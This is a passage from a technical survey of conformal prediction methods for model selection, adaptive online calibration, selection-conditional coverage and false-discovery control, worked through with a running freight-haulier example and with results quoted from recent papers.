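The best single model had an average width of 14.01. Efficiency-first selection produced narrower intervals because, in each sample, it favoured models whose margins had come out too small. Yang and Kuchibhotla's bound guarantees only about 80% coverage here, so the actual loss of two percentage points was mild by comparison. ModSel-CP also gained little over a simple split, narrowing the intervals by just under 2%. The leave-one-out variant, which repeats the selection with each calibration case removed in turn, is harder to compute and performed about equally well, so Liang and colleagues recommend the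 simpler version.

*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) uses the same method to choose models for even coverage across situations rather than for narrow sets. It also argues that leaving out the trial outcome, which is much faster, should typically reduce coverage by only about 1/n when a single case has little influence on the scores.

Discarding models with poor coverage before choosing the narrowest doesn't solve the problem. Li and Zhu (2026) point out in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* that a narrow model with slightly too little coverage can pass this check while the evidence against it is still weak. Their method keeps a list of every model that could still be the narrowest one with adequate coverage. With high probability, the list always includes the true narrowest adequate model,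 but a model picked from the list has no guaranteed coverage.

They also prove that no method with their guarantee can reliably settle on a narrow model whose miscoverage is exactly at the permitted rate, however long it runs. If the miscoverage is below that rate, the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, so halving the gap quadruples the number needed.

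### Choosing afresh in each case

All these methods pick one model for the average width of its sets and then use it for every case, but different models may be good at different cases. In an example by Hegazy and colleagues, the outcome is the absolute value of x plus noise. One model predicts x, which is right when x is positive, and the other predicts −x, which is right when x is negative. Using either model alone made the sets about 30% wider on average than choosing between them case by case with a correction that keeps the same coverage.

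Choosing the smallest set separately for each case, without a correction, can reduce coverage to zero. Hegazy and colleagues construct K sets such that, for each case, one picked at random is empty and the others contain every possible outcome. Each set therefore misses the outcome with probability 1/K, but the smallest set always misses it because it is always the empty one. With K = 10, every set has 90% coverage and the selected set has none. More calibration data would not help, because each set already has exactly its nominal coverage.

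Suppose the company compares the average bounds of the ten hauliers with equal bills over past loads, and signs a contract for all future loads with the haulier whose average is lowest. That choice doesn't depend on the prediction error for the next load, so with plenty of calibration data the bound fails about 5% of the time. If the company instead picks the haulier with the lowest bound for each load, the chosen bound fails 40% of the time.

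When one option is chosen for all cases, selection bias can come only from errors in the estimated margins, which shrink as the calibration set grows. For ten options, a million records and a 95% target, Yang and Kuchibhotla's bound guarantees 94.8% coverage for that option. But a policy that chooses actions by their bounds makes a new choice in every case, so the reassuring results about model selection don't apply to it. Its selection bias can also come from the prediction errors on each case, which calibration measures but doesn't reduce.

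### Stable random selection

Hegazy and colleagues, who presented their work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, protect case-by-case choices by making them partly random. They fix a reference distribution b over the K sets before seeing the sets for the new case. The selection rule may then depart from b by only a limited amount. If pᵢ is the probability of selecting set i, the rule is stable when, for every possible collection of sets,

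pᵢ ≤ e^η bᵢ + sᵢ, with the allowances sᵢ adding up to at most τ.

The rule may pick each set at most e^η times as often as the reference does, apart from a small amount of probability τ that it may assign to any sets. If each set fails with probability at most α, the selected set fails with probability at most αe^η + τ.

The proof is short. Take τ = 0. The chance that the selected set fails is the average of Σ pᵢ × 1{set i fails}, where the indicator is 1 if set i fails and 0 otherwise. Replacing each pᵢ by its cap can only increase the sum, so

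Pr(selected set fails) ≤ e^η Σ bᵢ Pr(set i fails) ≤ e^η α.

The sets may depend on one another in any way, and the selection rule may use all their sizes. For the selected set to have coverage of 1 − α, each set must have coverage of 1 − (α − τ)e^(−η) before selection.

Within these limits, the best rule is the solution of a linear program that Hegazy and colleagues call MinSE, for minimum stable expectation:

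minimise Σ pᵢ × sizeᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢ = 1 and the stability limits above.

With equal reference probabilities and τ = 0, MinSE assigns probability e^η/K to the smallest set, then to the next smallest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. If e^η = 2 and K is even, it picks at random from the smaller half of the sets. If e^η = K, it always picks the smallest, and each set may fail with probability at most α/K, which is the Bonferroni correction.

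In the worst-case example, MinSE selects the empty set with probability e^η/K + τ, which is the limit in the theorem, so no smaller correction would guarantee the target coverage in general. The correction is not too conservative for independent sets either. Hegazy and colleagues simulated sets that were each empty or complete according to a separate coin flip, and coverage after selection was almost exactly at the target, particularly with many sets.

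The table shows MinSE applied to the ten hauliers with equal bills, using equal reference probabilities, τ = 0 and a target failure rate of 5%. Heights are in standard deviations of the prediction error.

| Cap e^η | Haulier booked | Margin | Failure of the chosen bound | Average height of the chosen bound above the true cost | Fewest calibration records for a finite margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
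| 1 | Any of the ten, at random | 1.645 | 5.0% | 1.64 | 19 |
| 2 | One of the lowest five | 1.960 | 5.0% | 1.22 | 39 |
| 5 | One of the lowest two | 2.326 | 5.0% | 1.06 | 99 |
| 10 | The lowest | 2.576 | 4.9% | 1.04 | 199 |

Always booking the haulier with the lowest bound gives the best average bound here, but a cap of 5 does almost as well with half as many records. A low cap also limits how often the company can book a haulier that is far cheaper than the rest. With a cap of 2, it can book that haulier for only 20% of loads. The company can avoid this by giving that haulier a reference probability of one half, but it has to know in advance which haulier will be far cheaper.

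### Experiments with stable selection

Hegazy and colleagues tested their rules on synthetic data and on three public datasets of abalone, Californian house prices and bike rentals. They trained each model on only one region of the data, so the best model varied from case to case. The target coverage was 90%, and with η = 1 each set needed about 96% coverage before selection.

MinSE's intervals contained the true value more often than required, but on the synthetic data they were still shorter than those from ModSel-CP and from efficiency-first selection with a lowered α. They were competitive on abalone and house prices but longer on bike rentals. Choosing a model case by case helps only if different models do best on different cases. When all the models were trained on the same data, one was usually best everywhere, and MinSE gave longer intervals than methods that picked that model throughout.

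One version recalibrates after selection. It uses part of the calibration data to decide which model to select for each case, then applies that rule to the remaining records and ranks each record's score among the selected model's scores. The margin for new cases comes from those ranks, so it already reflects the selection. This version had coverage close to 90% and the shortest intervals on all four datasets when the models had different strengths.

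Another experiment predicted electricity prices over time, using ten forecasters whose quality kept changing. An existing method that weights forecasters by past performance produced intervals averaging 0.69 in length. Using those weights as the reference distribution, and then selecting by the current intervals, reduced the average to 0.32. Miscoverage was similar, at 9.4% and 9.6%, because the researchers had tuned the new method to match the old one's coverage. On a simulated time series, the average length fell only from 4.40 to 4.23.

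Wang and Wang (2026), in *Localized conformal model selection*, obtain exact average coverage without random selection. Their method picks the model with the shortest interval for each new case and makes the same kind of choice at every calibration case, so that it treats all cases equally. Because the new outcome is unknown, the method computes the shortest and longest intervals each model could have and allows for every model whose interval might be the shortest.

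In a simulation with 500 records and little noise, the average length was 0.92, compared with 1.33 for the best single model. With three times as much noise, it was 1.41 compared with 1.55. The paper describes the reduction in this simulation as roughly 25% to 35%, but its results show a reduction that large only for low noise. With more noise, the reduction was 8% to 9%.

### From sets to actions

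Wang and Wang's method and the recalibrated version both require knowing, for every calibration case, whether the selected set would have contained the outcome. The records always show this when several models predict the same outcome, but the freight company's records show it only when the rule selects the haulier that the dispatcher booked.

The stability theorem can be applied at the selection step without those missing bills. Hegazy and colleagues prove it for any unknown target, so the target can be the vector of costs, c = (c₁, …, c_K), which lists what each haulier would charge for the load. The set for haulier a then contains every cost vector whose a-th entry is at most U(x, a). It misses the true vector exactly when haulier a's bill would exceed U(x, a). If that happens with probability at most α′ for each haulier, and the policy is stable, the bill the company pays exceeds its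 bound with probability at most α′e^η + τ.

With a cap of 2, τ = 0 and a 5% target, each haulier's bound must therefore have 97.5% coverage over all arriving loads, including those the company would never give that haulier. If a dispatcher had picked only short trips for a haulier, a bound that held on 97.5% of them might still fail on long ones. A random rota avoids this problem because each haulier's past loads are then a random sample of all loads.

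As with the Bonferroni correction, the company can still pool its records across hauliers if it uses the rota's probabilities as the reference distribution. This works because the proof depends only on the average failure rate under that distribution. The policy may use the bounds, the budget and each haulier's speed, as long as it stays within the cap and makes its final draw with fresh randomness. This holds even though the bounds come from the calibration data, so the company doesn't need to fix its policy before calibration.

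The resulting 5% is still an average over all loads and hauliers. As with the intervals for a selected winner, the bound can fail almost every time the company books a haulier it rarely chooses.

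## Correcting the margin from the outcomes of chosen actions, 2021 to 2026

For each load, the freight company sees only the bill from the haulier it booked, which shows whether the bound it relied on held. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) uses this feedback to correct the margin after every decision. Gibbs and Candès designed ACI for data whose distribution changes over time (*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, 2021), but it also works when the policy's own choices cause the changes.

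### The update and its guarantee

ACI keeps the target miscoverage α fixed but calibrates at a working level αₜ, which changes from load to load. The margin for load t is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the calibration scores. When the bill arrives, errₜ is 1 if it exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and the next level is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is a small positive step size. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a failure lowers the level by 0.0095, which widens the margin. A success raises the level by 0.0005, so one failure cancels 19 successes.

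The level can't drift far. Below 0 the margin is infinite, the bound can't fail, and the level rises again. Above 1 the bound is minus infinity, which is certain to fail, and the level falls. Since every step is smaller than γ, the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up T updates gives

final level − α₁ = γ × (αT − number of failures),

and therefore

|failures/T − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT).

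With γ = 0.01 and a starting level of 0.1, the right-hand side is 91/T. The average error is within about 0.09 of the target after 1,000 decisions and within about 0.009 after 10,000.

Most of that allowance is for having too few failures. The level can fall by at most 0.11 from its start, so the number of failures can exceed αT by at most 11, however long the company runs the method. A later stretch of loads can have as many as 102 excess failures if the bounds have held long enough for the level to climb to its ceiling and it then falls to its floor.

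Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a 90% target and γ = 0.005. They plotted four stocks on which a fixed level had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On all four, ACI's coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would if each prediction failed independently with probability 10%.

### When the policy chooses by the bound

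The derivation counts failures of the bounds the company acted on, so it already includes any failures that selection causes. It doesn't use exchangeability or involve the nine hauliers the company turned down. It holds even if the company books the haulier with the lowest bound, retrains its policy every night or seeks out bad bounds, as long as the company counts an infinite bound as a success. If an infinite bound stops the company from booking anyone and it skips the update, the level stays below zero and the company never books again.

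In the example of ten hauliers with equal bills, the lowest bound fails 40% of the time at the ordinary margin of 1.645. ACI lowers the working level until that rate is 5%, at a level of about 0.005 and a margin of 2.57. This is almost exactly the Bonferroni margin, but ACI doesn't need the number of hauliers to reach it. At a company where the errors come only from noise in the bills, the chosen bound already fails 5% of the time, so the margin stays near 1.645. The outcomes of the companies' own bookings distinguish these two cases, which a calibration set can't do.

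Suppose the level starts at 0.05. With a step size of γ = 0.01, the company never has more than six excess failures. But each failure lowers the level by more than 0.005, the value at which it should settle, so most failures push it below zero, and about a fifth of loads have no finite bound. With γ = 0.001, the level is steady once it reaches 0.005, but the company has about 45 excess failures before then, mostly in the first few hundred loads.

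If the booking rule never changed, the company could avoid this trade-off by recalibrating on its own past bookings. ACI is more useful when the policy or the market keeps changing.

### What a long-run average leaves open

ACI does not guarantee coverage for the next load. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes that the usual one-step guarantee is impossible for arbitrary sequences, so online methods guarantee only average coverage over time. Some later methods aim for online coverage among selected cases.

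Like marginal coverage, a long-run average can hide failures concentrated on one kind of load, such as long trips. A method can even meet the target without using the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives an example that mixes the widest and narrowest possible sets in the right proportions. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar cycle of infinite and empty sets as a baseline. For the freight company, this would mean 19 infinite bounds followed by one that is certain to fail. ACI at γ = 0.01 behaves similarly, though less extremely, in the example above, and Gibbs and Candès warn that large steps can make its sets swing between too wide and too narrow.

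Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out how much of this instability is unavoidable. They require the failure rate after T rounds to be within κT^(−β) of the target on every possible sequence, where κ is a constant and a larger β is stricter. When the data are in fact independent draws from one distribution, the gaps between each round's coverage and the target, summed over T rounds, must grow at least as fast as √T if β is at most ½, and at least as fast as T^β if β is larger. Ordinary split conformal prediction also accumulates errors of order √T, so a long-run guarantee with β = ½ does not worsen the growth rate.

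ACI with a constant step has β = 1, and its error per round does not shrink to zero. Shrinking the steps helps, but at β = ½ the total error still grows as T^0.75. Gui and colleagues reach the minimum by using split conformal sets and overriding them only when the running count of failures is about to exceed its limit.

Another limitation is that ACI widens the margin only after a failure. If the bounds never fail, the level keeps rising until they do, so ACI uses up its 5% allowance even where the company would prefer fewer failures. That may be acceptable for freight bills but not for collisions. A method can keep the running count of failures below its limit at all times, but according to *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026), this can require larger prediction sets, because even a perfectly calibrated method sometimes exceeds the limit by chance.

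### Late and missing bills

Hauliers may send their bills weeks after the trip. If the bill for each load arrives 30 loads later, the company acts on 30 more bounds before the first failure affects the margin. At a 40% failure rate, about 12 of those bounds fail.

The effect of late feedback on the long-run guarantee depends on how the company applies it. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version in which each outcome updates the level that produced its own prediction. With a delay of 30, this is equivalent to running 30 separate, interleaved ACI sequences, and the bound is 30 times as wide as without delay. At γ = 0.01 and a starting level of 0.1, the bound allows a deviation of up to 27 percentage points after 10,000 loads.

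Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, show that a single shared threshold, updated whenever an outcome arrives, does much better. A delay of up to d rounds adds only (d + 1)/T to the bound, or 0.3 points in this example. They also study feedback that goes missing because nobody can follow up every case, as when a hospital can monitor only a limited number of patients. If the system can track K pending outcomes at a time, their method's deviation shrinks in proportion to (d/T)^(K/(K+1)) instead of d/T. A capacity on the order of ln(T/d), about 6 here, is enough to restore the d/T rate.

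### Adjusting the decision directly

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the feedback to the decision and do without a bound. A single number λ sets how aggressive the decisions are, and after each one

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

where ℓₜ is the loss, between 0 and 1, ε is the permitted average loss, and η is the step size. The freight company could book the fastest haulier whose predicted bill is at most λₜ and count a loss of 1 whenever the actual bill breaks the budget. With ε = 5% and η = €10, each breach lowers the limit on predicted bills by €9.50, and each bill within budget raises it by €0.50.

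The guarantee needs a safe setting. There must be a value λ_safe such that keeping λ at or below it for K steps brings the average loss over those steps down to ε or less. The average loss after t decisions is then at most

ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

If λ_safe is €200 below the starting limit and works immediately (K = 1), the excess is at most 21/t, or 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 loads. A prediction set always has a safe setting because it can be made infinite, but a real decision may not have one. To have one, the freight company would need something like a fixed-price haulier within its budget.

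Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on one video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, with a simulated robot crossing a busy area among the recorded pedestrians. The controller adjusted the robot's penalty for being near people, aiming to keep its average distance from the nearest person at 2 metres or more. The ACI planner instead put prediction sets around the pedestrians' future positions and steered around them.

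| Planner | Time to goal | Average distance to nearest person | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for being near people | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | Yes |
| ACI, three step sizes including zero | 24.7–27.2 s | 4.6–5.2 m | Yes, at all three |
| Conformal controller, smallest step size | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller, three larger step sizes | 16.2–17.4 s | 3.6–4.0 m | No |
| Fixed, very cautious | Never arrived | 6.3 m | No |

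The controller was about 29% faster than ACI because it ignored prediction errors that didn't affect the robot's path. ACI enlarged its sets after mispredicting a distant pedestrian, and the larger sets blocked the robot. But every planner in the table met the 2-metre average, including the ones that hit someone. The average distance was therefore a poor measure of safety, and the guarantee can't explain why the three successful runs avoided a collision.

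In a simulated factory, a robot grasped items from a conveyor belt, and the loss was the share of items it failed to grasp. The controller kept failures to the 5% target over 1,000 runs. In this simulation, the target was a better measure of the harm. The theory doesn't guarantee that the decisions will be useful. In a stock-trading simulation with bad predictions, the controller held losses to the limit but didn't earn the best return.

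### Safe reinforcement learning and language-model agents

Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, add an ACI margin to a safety filter for robots that learn to predict their own motion. A barrier function h is positive in safe states, and the filter limits how much h may fall in one step. The robot predicts whether an action meets this limit, subtracting a margin based on its past prediction errors, and takes the permitted action closest to the one its planner proposed.

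The researchers simulated a mobile robot avoiding an obstacle and a pendulum balancing upright, with ten training runs of 50 episodes each. The lowest value of h stayed above zero with all three models they used to learn the motion. Without the margin, the mobile robot hit the obstacle.

The paper's theorem is that the limit holds with probability 1 − α at each step, but the proof relies on the ordinary conformal guarantee, which requires exchangeable errors. ACI guarantees only that the margin holds at a rate of 1 − α on average over the long run. At α = 5%, the margin could fail on 15 of the 300 steps in a mobile-robot episode and still meet that average. Isolated failures need not cause a collision, because h can fall too fast for one step and still be positive. The simulations therefore support combining the barrier and margin, but they don't establish a 95% guarantee at every step.

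Si, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, train a policy that decides when to supplement a cheap language model with an expensive one. In each of up to four rounds, the policy can accept the small Llama model's answer, accept GPT-4o's answer or try another round. It follows every option whose probability is at least a threshold κ, so it may return several answers. A question counts as covered if the correct answer is among them, or if no sequence of choices would have produced it. After each training episode, feedback on coverage adjusts κ. The printed update raises κ after a miss, which would shrink the answer sets. This is presumably a sign error, since measured coverage was close to the target.

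The table compares the method (CCPO) with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) policies whose conformal threshold was set separately. Costs are in cents for 200 test questions, and the coverage target is 90%.

| Test and small model | CCPO | CPO, threshold from held-out data | CPO, threshold from feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 2 | 6.6¢, 90.2% | 7.8¢, 90.5% | 7.5¢, 89.7% |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.2 | 7.1¢, 90.1% | 8.0¢, 93.2% | 8.8¢, 87.5% |
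| MMLU, Llama 2 | 7.9¢, 92.0% | 22.3¢, 90.2% | 19.1¢, 90.1% |
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 | 10.8¢, 90.1% | 12.1¢, 91.7% | 11.8¢, 87.8% |

CCPO had the lowest cost of the three in every row, but it returned an average of 2.1 (third row) to 3.2 (second row) answers per question. A CPO policy that gave a single answer covered only 70% to 86% of questions. Si and colleagues recalibrate the final policy on 200 held-out questions, because coverage under the online updates converges to the target only if the policy itself converges. The policy is fixed by then and produces its own calibration cases, so the finished system's guarantee is the ordinary conformal one and doesn't come from the feedback.

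### Seeing only the chosen action's result

Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback*, study a problem closer to the freight company's. A ride-sharing platform, for example, has several rules for deciding which drivers to contact about a request. It learns whether the rule it used found a driver and at what cost, but not what the other rules would have done. It wants to achieve a success rate of φ at the lowest cost.

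The method gives success a weight λ and picks the rule with the lowest value of estimated cost − λ × estimated success rate, using optimistic estimates for rules it has seldom tried. It then updates λ with the ACI update, λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(φ − Yₜ), where Yₜ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If λ reaches a ceiling Λ, the platform contacts everyone, which the method assumes is certain to succeed. If λ falls to zero, the platform contacts no one and is certain to fail. These two actions keep λ in range, so the success rate over any L consecutive rounds after a short start-up phase is within (Λ + 2η)/(ηL) of φ. If the requests are independent draws from one distribution, the total extra cost over T rounds, compared with the best policy, grows only slightly faster than √T.

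Standard methods for such problems cap λ at Λ, and Gollapudi and colleagues show that this can break the guarantee. In one simulation, a low-cost option worked for 800 rounds, failed for the next 500 and then recovered. The capped method kept choosing it throughout the failures because its record still looked good and λ could not rise further. The uncapped method switched to the safe option whenever λ reached 2. With η = 0.05, the uncapped method is guaranteed to fall at most 42 successes short of the 50% target over those 500 rounds, while a method that failed every time would fall 250 short.

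Requiring a certain failure at λ = 0 is harder to justify where failures do harm. The freight company would have to exceed its budget on purpose after a run of good results. If it dropped this requirement, the ceiling alone would still limit the total shortfall since the start. But λ could then fall far below zero during a long run of good results, and many bills could exceed the budget before λ climbed back.

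## Coverage for the cases a rule selects, 2022 to 2026

Feedback can hold the long-run failure rate at 5%, but it doesn't give the company a probability for the next load it accepts. Selection-conditional coverage does. For a company with one haulier, which accepts some loads and turns down others, it requires that

Pr(bill ≤ bound | the rule accepted the load) ≥ 1 − α.

According to the review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), statisticians have worked with the distribution of the data given the selection since at least 1973. The conditional interval of Andrews and colleagues follows this approach and requires normal errors, while the conformal methods require only exchangeability. The conformal methods can also reach their coverage target with finite sets, because the target is an average over the accepted loads and does not require 95% coverage in every situation.

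### Two ways to count misses

Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proposed a related target in 2005, the false coverage rate. It is the expected value of

(selected cases whose bounds fail) / (selected cases),

where the ratio counts as zero if the rule selects nothing.

Suppose loads arrive one at a time, the rule accepts one in twenty, and every accepted bill exceeds its bound. Selection-conditional coverage is then 0%, but the false coverage rate is only 5%, because 19 times in 20 the rule accepts nothing and the ratio is zero. Jin and Ren (2025) point out in *Confidence on the focal* that with a single new case, any set with marginal coverage of 1 − α already keeps the false coverage rate at α or below. A company that decides load by load therefore gains nothing from controlling this rate beyond what marginal coverage already provides.

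The two measures can also differ in the other direction. Suppose the company decides on a batch of loads each day. On half the days it accepts one load, whose bound fails half the time. On the other days it accepts nine, whose bounds always hold. It accepts an average of five loads a day, with an average of 0.25 bound failures, so the bounds fail for 5% of accepted loads. But the false coverage rate averages the daily share of bounds that fail. That share averages 50% on one-load days and 0% on nine-load days, so the rate is 25%. Jin and Ren rule this out by requiring coverage to hold separately for each number of loads the rule might accept. This stronger requirement implies control of the false coverage rate, but it can leave fewer calibration cases to compare with.

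### Swapping calibration cases with the new case

Coverage can drop substantially among selected cases. In a drug-screening example that Jin and Ren cite, prediction sets with 99% nominal coverage missed the true outcome for more than 30% of the compounds the sets marked as active.

An early remedy was to put the calibration cases through the same selection. Yajie Bao and colleagues published a method of this kind, SCOP, in 2024, and Bao, Huo and colleagues (2025) describe it again in *CAP*. SCOP applies the threshold used on the new cases to the calibration cases, keeps those that pass, and takes the margin from their scores. It is exact for some selection rules, such as taking a fixed number of the most promising new cases, but only approximate for many others, because a calibration case can influence the threshold it has to pass.

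Jin and Ren's method, called JOMI, asks of each calibration case whether the rule would have selected it in the new case's place. For the freight company it works as follows:

1. Apply the rule to the new load, and continue only if the rule accepts it.
2. Swap the new load with one calibration load, so that the calibration load is up for decision and the new load sits among the records. If the rule uses recorded bills, give the new load a trial bill y.
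3. Apply the rule again, and keep the calibration load if the rule accepts it in its new position. Repeat this for every calibration load.
4. Let k be the number of loads kept. The margin is the ⌈(1−α)(k+1)⌉-th smallest of their scores, and y belongs in the final set if its own score is no larger.

For example, suppose three calibration loads have predicted bills of €850, €945 and €1,055, and the rule accepts any new load predicted below their average, €950. A new load predicted at €900 passes. A simple filter at €950 would keep the first two calibration loads. But if the €945 load swaps places with the new one, the average falls to €935 and the rule rejects the €945 load, so only the €850 load stays.

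Swapping restores exchangeability by discarding the calibration loads that the rule would have rejected in the new load's position. Suppose we know the combined set of new and calibration loads, but not which load is new. Before we apply the rule, each load is equally likely to be the new one. Learning that the rule accepted the new load eliminates those it would have rejected in that position, while the k kept loads and the new load itself remain equally likely. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to k + 1, the property that ordinary conformal prediction relies on.

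Coverage given selection is then at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α plus the average of 1/(k + 1). The rule may be a black box, but the order of the calibration cases must not affect it.

### Accepting loads under a budget

Suppose true bills average €1,000 with a standard deviation of €100, and the prediction errors are independent of the bills and have the same standard deviation. The company accepts a load if its predicted bill is at most €900, so it accepts 24% of loads. If each bound is the predicted bill plus the ordinary 95% margin of €164, about 18% of accepted bills exceed their bounds.

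This rule depends only on the load's own prediction, so a swap doesn't change its decision. JOMI keeps the calibration loads predicted at €900 or less, about 240 of 999. The 95th percentile of their scores is about €223, and with that margin 5% of accepted bills exceed their bounds.

Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction multiplies α by the share of cases selected. With 24% accepted, each bound would have a miscoverage of 1.2%, and the margin would be €226, almost the same as JOMI's here. But if the errors came only from noise in the bills, the accepted loads would have the same scores as the rest, and JOMI's margin would return to €164, while the correction's would stay at €226.

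The 5% is still an average over the accepted loads. With the €223 margin, a load predicted to cost €900 exceeds its bound 0.7% of the time, while one predicted to cost €700 exceeds its bound 15% of the time, because an unusually low prediction is more likely to be a mistake. If the company later lowers its limit to €700, it has to recalibrate.

### Experiments on drugs and hospital stays

The preprint of Jin and Ren's *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) reports tests on 41,127 compounds screened for activity against HIV. A small neural network predicted whether each compound was active. In one experiment, the researchers drew 2,500 calibration and 2,500 test compounds, then selected test compounds in order of prediction, highest first, until their simulated development costs used up a budget. They repeated this 500 times.

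Among the selected compounds, ordinary conformal sets left out the true label too often when the researchers used a simple score, the probability the network gave to the wrong answer. With adaptive prediction sets, a standard score for classification, this happened less often than the target rate allowed. JOMI's miscoverage was close to the target with both scores.

Selection can therefore push coverage above the target as well as below it, so a company that adds a fixed margin may widen sets that were already too wide. Because marginal coverage is an average, it permits extreme cases. When the researchers set the permitted miscoverage at 80% and selected the compounds with the lowest predictions, the ordinary adaptive sets for those compounds were empty. The sets for other compounds covered often enough that the overall average still met the target.

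In the experiment closest to choosing by a cost bound, Jin and Ren used records of intensive care stays, with 3,000 calibration and 2,000 test patients, and selected patients whose preliminary upper bound was below six days. This rule depends on recorded outcomes because they determine the preliminary margin. As in ModSel-CP, adding one trial outcome can move that margin by at most one rank, so the method needs to check only a few cases.

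At low permitted error rates, the ordinary sets for these patients missed the true value more often than permitted, as expected from the argument about low bounds. The recalibrated sets had almost exactly the target coverage. At high permitted error rates, the recalibrated sets sometimes consisted of separate pieces, which would be awkward for a company that wants one upper limit.

These experiments split each dataset at random, so exchangeability held by construction. They confirm that the method handles complicated selection rules, including an approximate solver for a budget problem, but they don't test the method on future compounds or patients that differ from the recorded ones.

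### Rules that change as cases arrive

A company that decides load by load may also adjust its rule as it goes, for example by lowering its limit on predicted bills after accepting many loads. The order of past loads then affects the current rule, which violates JOMI's assumption. Most of the methods that follow assume the company eventually learns the outcome of every past load, including those it turned down.

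Bao and colleagues developed Calibration after Adaptive Pick (CAP) for this setting. In one simulated run with a 10% target, ordinary conformal intervals missed 20.95% of the selected outcomes and CAP's missed 7.62%. An older method, LORD-CI, controls the false coverage rate by lowering each interval's permitted miscoverage. Its intervals missed 1.59% but were much wider.

Sale and Ramdas (2025), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, found an error in the coverage proof for an earlier version of CAP. That version kept a past load if the current rule would accept it and the rule in force when it arrived would have treated the new load the same way. Swapping the new load with any one kept load therefore leaves every later rule unchanged. But the rank argument requires all the kept loads to be interchangeable, and the rule from one past load's date may treat that load and the new load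 alike but treat another kept load differently.

Sale and Ramdas confirmed the coverage failure in a million simulated runs, each with 10 initial cases and 20 new ones. Their fix, EXPRESS, keeps a past case only if every rule so far would have treated it the same as the new case. This met the coverage target, but about 18% of the intervals were infinite because too few past cases qualified. In a longer simulation, that share rose steadily. Checking only the last k rules reduced the problem, as did combining EXPRESS with intervals calibrated on the initial cases.

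The published version of CAP has a different condition, which requires agreement only on the dates of past loads that the current rule would accept, so it always keeps at least as many loads as EXPRESS. Bao and colleagues prove selection-conditional coverage and control of the false coverage rate for rules that depend on the past only through earlier decisions. They report that their condition is conservative and sometimes produces infinite intervals. When a rule only becomes stricter over time, they recommend the simpler filter, which is exact in that case.

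*Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) removes the restriction on the rule. Its method, PEMI, randomly shuffles the whole sequence many times, including the new case with a trial outcome. It keeps the shuffles in which the rule would select whichever case lands in the last position, and compares the new case's score with the scores of those cases. The guarantee is exact for any rule and any fixed number of shuffles, provided the data are exchangeable. In the paper's experiments, PEMI also gave infinite sets less often than EXPRESS. PEMI needs extra computation because the rule has to run again for every shuffle and, in general, for every trial outcome, but Zheng and Jin derive shortcuts for several common rules.

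*Online selective conformal inference* drops exchangeability for its main guarantee. Its method, OnlineSCI, works like adaptive conformal inference but updates its threshold only after a selected case, so the freight company would need only the bills of the loads it accepted. The predictor may change at every step. For any sequence of data, the share of failures among the first N selected cases is at most

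α + (B + γ₁)/(N × γ_N),

where B is the largest possible score and γ_N is the step size at the N-th selection. With the paper's default, step sizes shrink in proportion to N^(−3/4). If the first step equals B, the second term is 2/N^(1/4), which is still 20 percentage points after 10,000 selections.

That worst-case bound is too loose to be useful for a 5% target. But if the data come from one stable distribution and meet further regularity conditions, the error probability for each selected case, given everything observed before it, approaches α. In simulations, the share of failures settled near the target.

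### Controlling the share of false picks

A company with a fixed budget may not need a bound on each bill. It may only want few of the loads it accepts to go over budget. Conformal selection, which Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2022, controls that share directly. For a batch of m new loads and n calibration loads, it works in three steps:

1. For each new load, count the calibration loads that looked at least as cheap relative to the budget but went over it. Add one and divide by n + 1. The result is a conformal p-value.
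2. Sort the p-values, and find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most qk/m, where q is the permitted share of false picks.
3. Accept the k loads with the smallest p-values.

With 999 calibration loads, 100 new ones and q = 10%, the company can accept 20 loads if the twentieth-smallest p-value is at most 0.02. About two of the 100 new loads would be over budget and still have a p-value that low, which is 10% of the 20 accepted. The expected share of accepted loads that are over budget, called the false discovery rate, is at most q when the loads are independent draws from one distribution.

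Conformal selection avoids some of the trouble with bounds because it selects loads and controls the selection errors in one step. But it doesn't limit how far a false pick exceeds the budget. It also has the same weakness as the false coverage rate when loads arrive one at a time, since a batch with no picks counts as having no errors. A company that wants bounds on the picked loads can apply JOMI afterwards, with conformal selection as the selection rule.

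The company has to fix q before it sees the data. If 10% leaves it with three loads when it needs twenty, raising q to get them invalidates the guarantee. In 2026, Zhu and Simeone, in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, proposed a version that allows the choice to come last. It gives each over-budget calibration load a score that rises with how cheap the load looked, and every other calibration load a score near zero. It scores each new load as if it were over budget, then divides that score by the average of all the calibration scores and the new one. If the k-th largest of these ratios is E, the estimated share of false picks among the top k loads is

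m/(k × E), capped at 1.

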